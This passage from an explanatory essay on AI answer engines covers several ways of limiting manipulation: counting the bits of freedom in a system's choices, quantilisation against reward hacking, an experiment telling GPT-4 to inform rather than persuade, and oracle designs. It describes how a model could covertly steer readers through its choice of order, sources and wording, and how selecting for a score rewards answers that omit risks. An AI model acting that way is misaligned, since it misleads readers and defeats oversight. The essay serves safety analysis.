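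Counting bits also gives a rough measure of how much freedom an ordinary answer engine has:

bits = log₂(number of versions the system can choose from)

Ten items can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so the choice of order can carry about 21.8 bits. An engine that controls only the order of ten fixed items can therefore send more than four times the five bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example.

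| What the system chooses | Possible versions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 32 approved answers | 32 | 5 |
| Which ten of 20 pages to use | 184,756 | 17.5 |
| The order of ten items | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| One of two suitable words at each of 100 places | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

A fixed or random order removes all 21.8 bits, as long as the model does not control it. If the model produces the "random" order itself, it can still choose the order. If it writes the headings for an alphabetical order, it can choose which side comes first, because "Advantages" comes before "Dangers" but "Harms" comes before "Positives". Even without control of the order, the engine in the table's example has 17.5 bits of freedom from choosing the pages and 100 from choosing the words.

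The number of bits depends only on how many versions the system can choose from, so it doesn't measure their effect on readers. Swapping the last two items in a list takes as much freedom as swapping the first two, but probably affects readers much less. Even one bit can have a large effect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the choice between a summary of benefits and a summary of harms left the two groups of readers half a standard deviation apart.

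A low count lets people inspect everything the system might produce. A reviewer could read 32 answers in an afternoon, but checking every possible order of ten items, at one minute per order, would take almost seven years without a break.

### Drawing from the better answers instead of taking the top one

An engine can also write many answers, score them automatically and show the highest-scoring one. That answer may be the one that best exploits a flaw in the score. If the score predicts user ratings, for example, an answer about raw milk might win because it leaves out unwelcome information about infections. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where selecting more strongly for a high score keeps raising the score but lowers the true quality.

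Quantilisation limits how strongly the system favours high-scoring answers. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a base distribution, which describes ordinary answers and how common each one is. These might be the answers that careful human writers would give. The system ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q and draws one at random, with more common answers more likely to be drawn. Ordinary sampling draws from all the answers.

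This method puts a ceiling on harm. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, a quantiliser never gives an answer more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of answer a, Q(a) is its probability under quantilisation and c(a) is the harm it does, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up all the answers gives

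Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of an ordinary answer when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common answers about raw milk. The one with the highest score leaves out the infection risk and does 50 units of harm, while the others do none.

| Method | Chance of the harmful answer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
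| Draw any ordinary answer | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Draw from the best tenth (q = 0.1) | 1% | 0.5 |
| Draw from the best hundredth (q = 0.01) | 10% | 5 |
| Take the highest score | 100% | 50 |

The harm reaches the ceiling here because the bad answer ranks at the top. If it ranked near the bottom, quantilisation would eliminate it.

The simple version of the bound assumes that harm is never negative. In Carey's more general version, the score may overstate an answer's true value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can understate the value without limit, quantilisation gives no guarantee, and the safest strategy is to imitate the base distribution.

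The guarantee also depends on how good the ordinary answers are. If 5% of them omit the infection risk and these score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will omit it half the time. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the ceilings multiply across replies. If a chatbot quantilises each of three replies at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of replies can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it ordinarily would be.

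Tests of the method have had mixed results, and they used games and robotics tasks, not written answers. Carey compared quantilisers on three tasks with systems that maximised a flawed score and with systems that only imitated human players. In a pinball game, for instance, the flaw was that the score did not penalise trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation on one, in which a simulated robot had to hop, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

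*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on models that control robots. The method chooses among 75 candidate actions, favoring those with high scores but not always taking the top one. In one condition with a flawed score, robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without any selection, 48.7% when they always took the top action, and 53.0% with this method. Favoring high scores much less strongly lost most of the gain. An answer engine would also have to choose how strongly to favor high-scoring answers, but without a count of completed tasks to guide it.

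### A chatbot told to inform, not persuade

A much simpler way to remove the model's aim of persuading is to instruct it to inform. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how this instruction affects people who believe a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a theory they found credible and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average rating was 81.8. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 and rated their confidence again.

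In the standard version, the model was instructed to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory. In the informing version, it was instead asked to give accurate information about the evidence. In other versions, the model was asked for short replies, participants were told about the persuasive aim, or the model was forbidden to use evidence and reasoning.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
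|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Inform | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Persuade in short replies | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Persuade, with the aim disclosed | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Removing the evidence reduced the shift by about 65%, but removing the aim to persuade did not detectably reduce it. The experiment was too small to show that the aim made no difference, since it could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points. The informing version could still have been about a third less persuasive than the standard one.

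The instruction to inform also required the model to explain why each claim was true or false, what this implied about the theory as a whole, and how it bore on the participant's own reasons. If the theory was false, an accurate reply was therefore an argument against it. When GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation, the informing version scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on building rapport but about the same on factual rebuttal, so the instruction had made the model less friendly without much changing its argument.

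A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, came closer to the format of an answer engine. A single persuasive message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. However, the message addressed reasons the participant had just written down, and an answer engine would rarely have those.

If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a system can steer them through its choice of facts even when it doesn't aim to persuade. Costello and colleagues cite similar evidence from politics, where AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using factual claims. An engine could follow an instruction to inform and still change its readers' views considerably if it retrieved only pages that were accurate but favoured raw milk.

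The result for the version that disclosed the aim is compatible with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a notice about a chatbot's purpose halved its influence, though the two seem to conflict. The interval for the difference from the standard version allows for a reduction of up to 6.1 points, more than half of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues' notice was also weaker, because it added one sentence about the aim to a text that still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental".

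The experiment tested an instruction, whereas a counterfactual oracle changes which answers earn a reward. A model told to inform may keep habits from training, such as making its answers sound convincing. The result therefore does not refute the oracle proposal, but it shows that a model can have a large influence without a persuasive goal.

### Unanswerable questions and unintended tilt

Few of the questions people ask an answer engine would suit a counterfactual oracle. For example, "What should I know about raw milk?" has no result that a program could check next month. An engine could instead forecast how many of 100,000 raw milk drinkers will fall ill, but the score would cover only the number, so the system could still surround it with any explanation. Reader ratings cannot replace the score, because people have to read an answer before they can rate it.

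*Contest*, a forum post offering prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, acknowledges that, in exchange for safety, users of both designs can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean. That would remove much of what people use answer engines for, including follow-up questions that might help a reader discover an omission.

Armstrong and O'Rourke can reply that they chose the hardest case on purpose. They argue that a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent and uncooperative system will also be safe with a weaker one. This is a reasonable argument about manipulation, and losing some convenience would matter little if the alternative were a system that could talk its users into anything.

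The argument does not extend to unintended slant, which can mislead the reader even when the system has no motive to do so. If official records capture only one in ten raw milk infections, a counterfactual oracle scored against them will learn to forecast a tenth of the true number. A low-bandwidth oracle passes on any slant in its list, and a quantiliser can amplify any in its ordinary answers.

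A company could still adopt part of the counterfactual design by excluding clicks, purchases and changes of opinion from the rewards used to train its answer engine. This would give the model less incentive to influence readers, but the company would still have to check the finished answers for slant.
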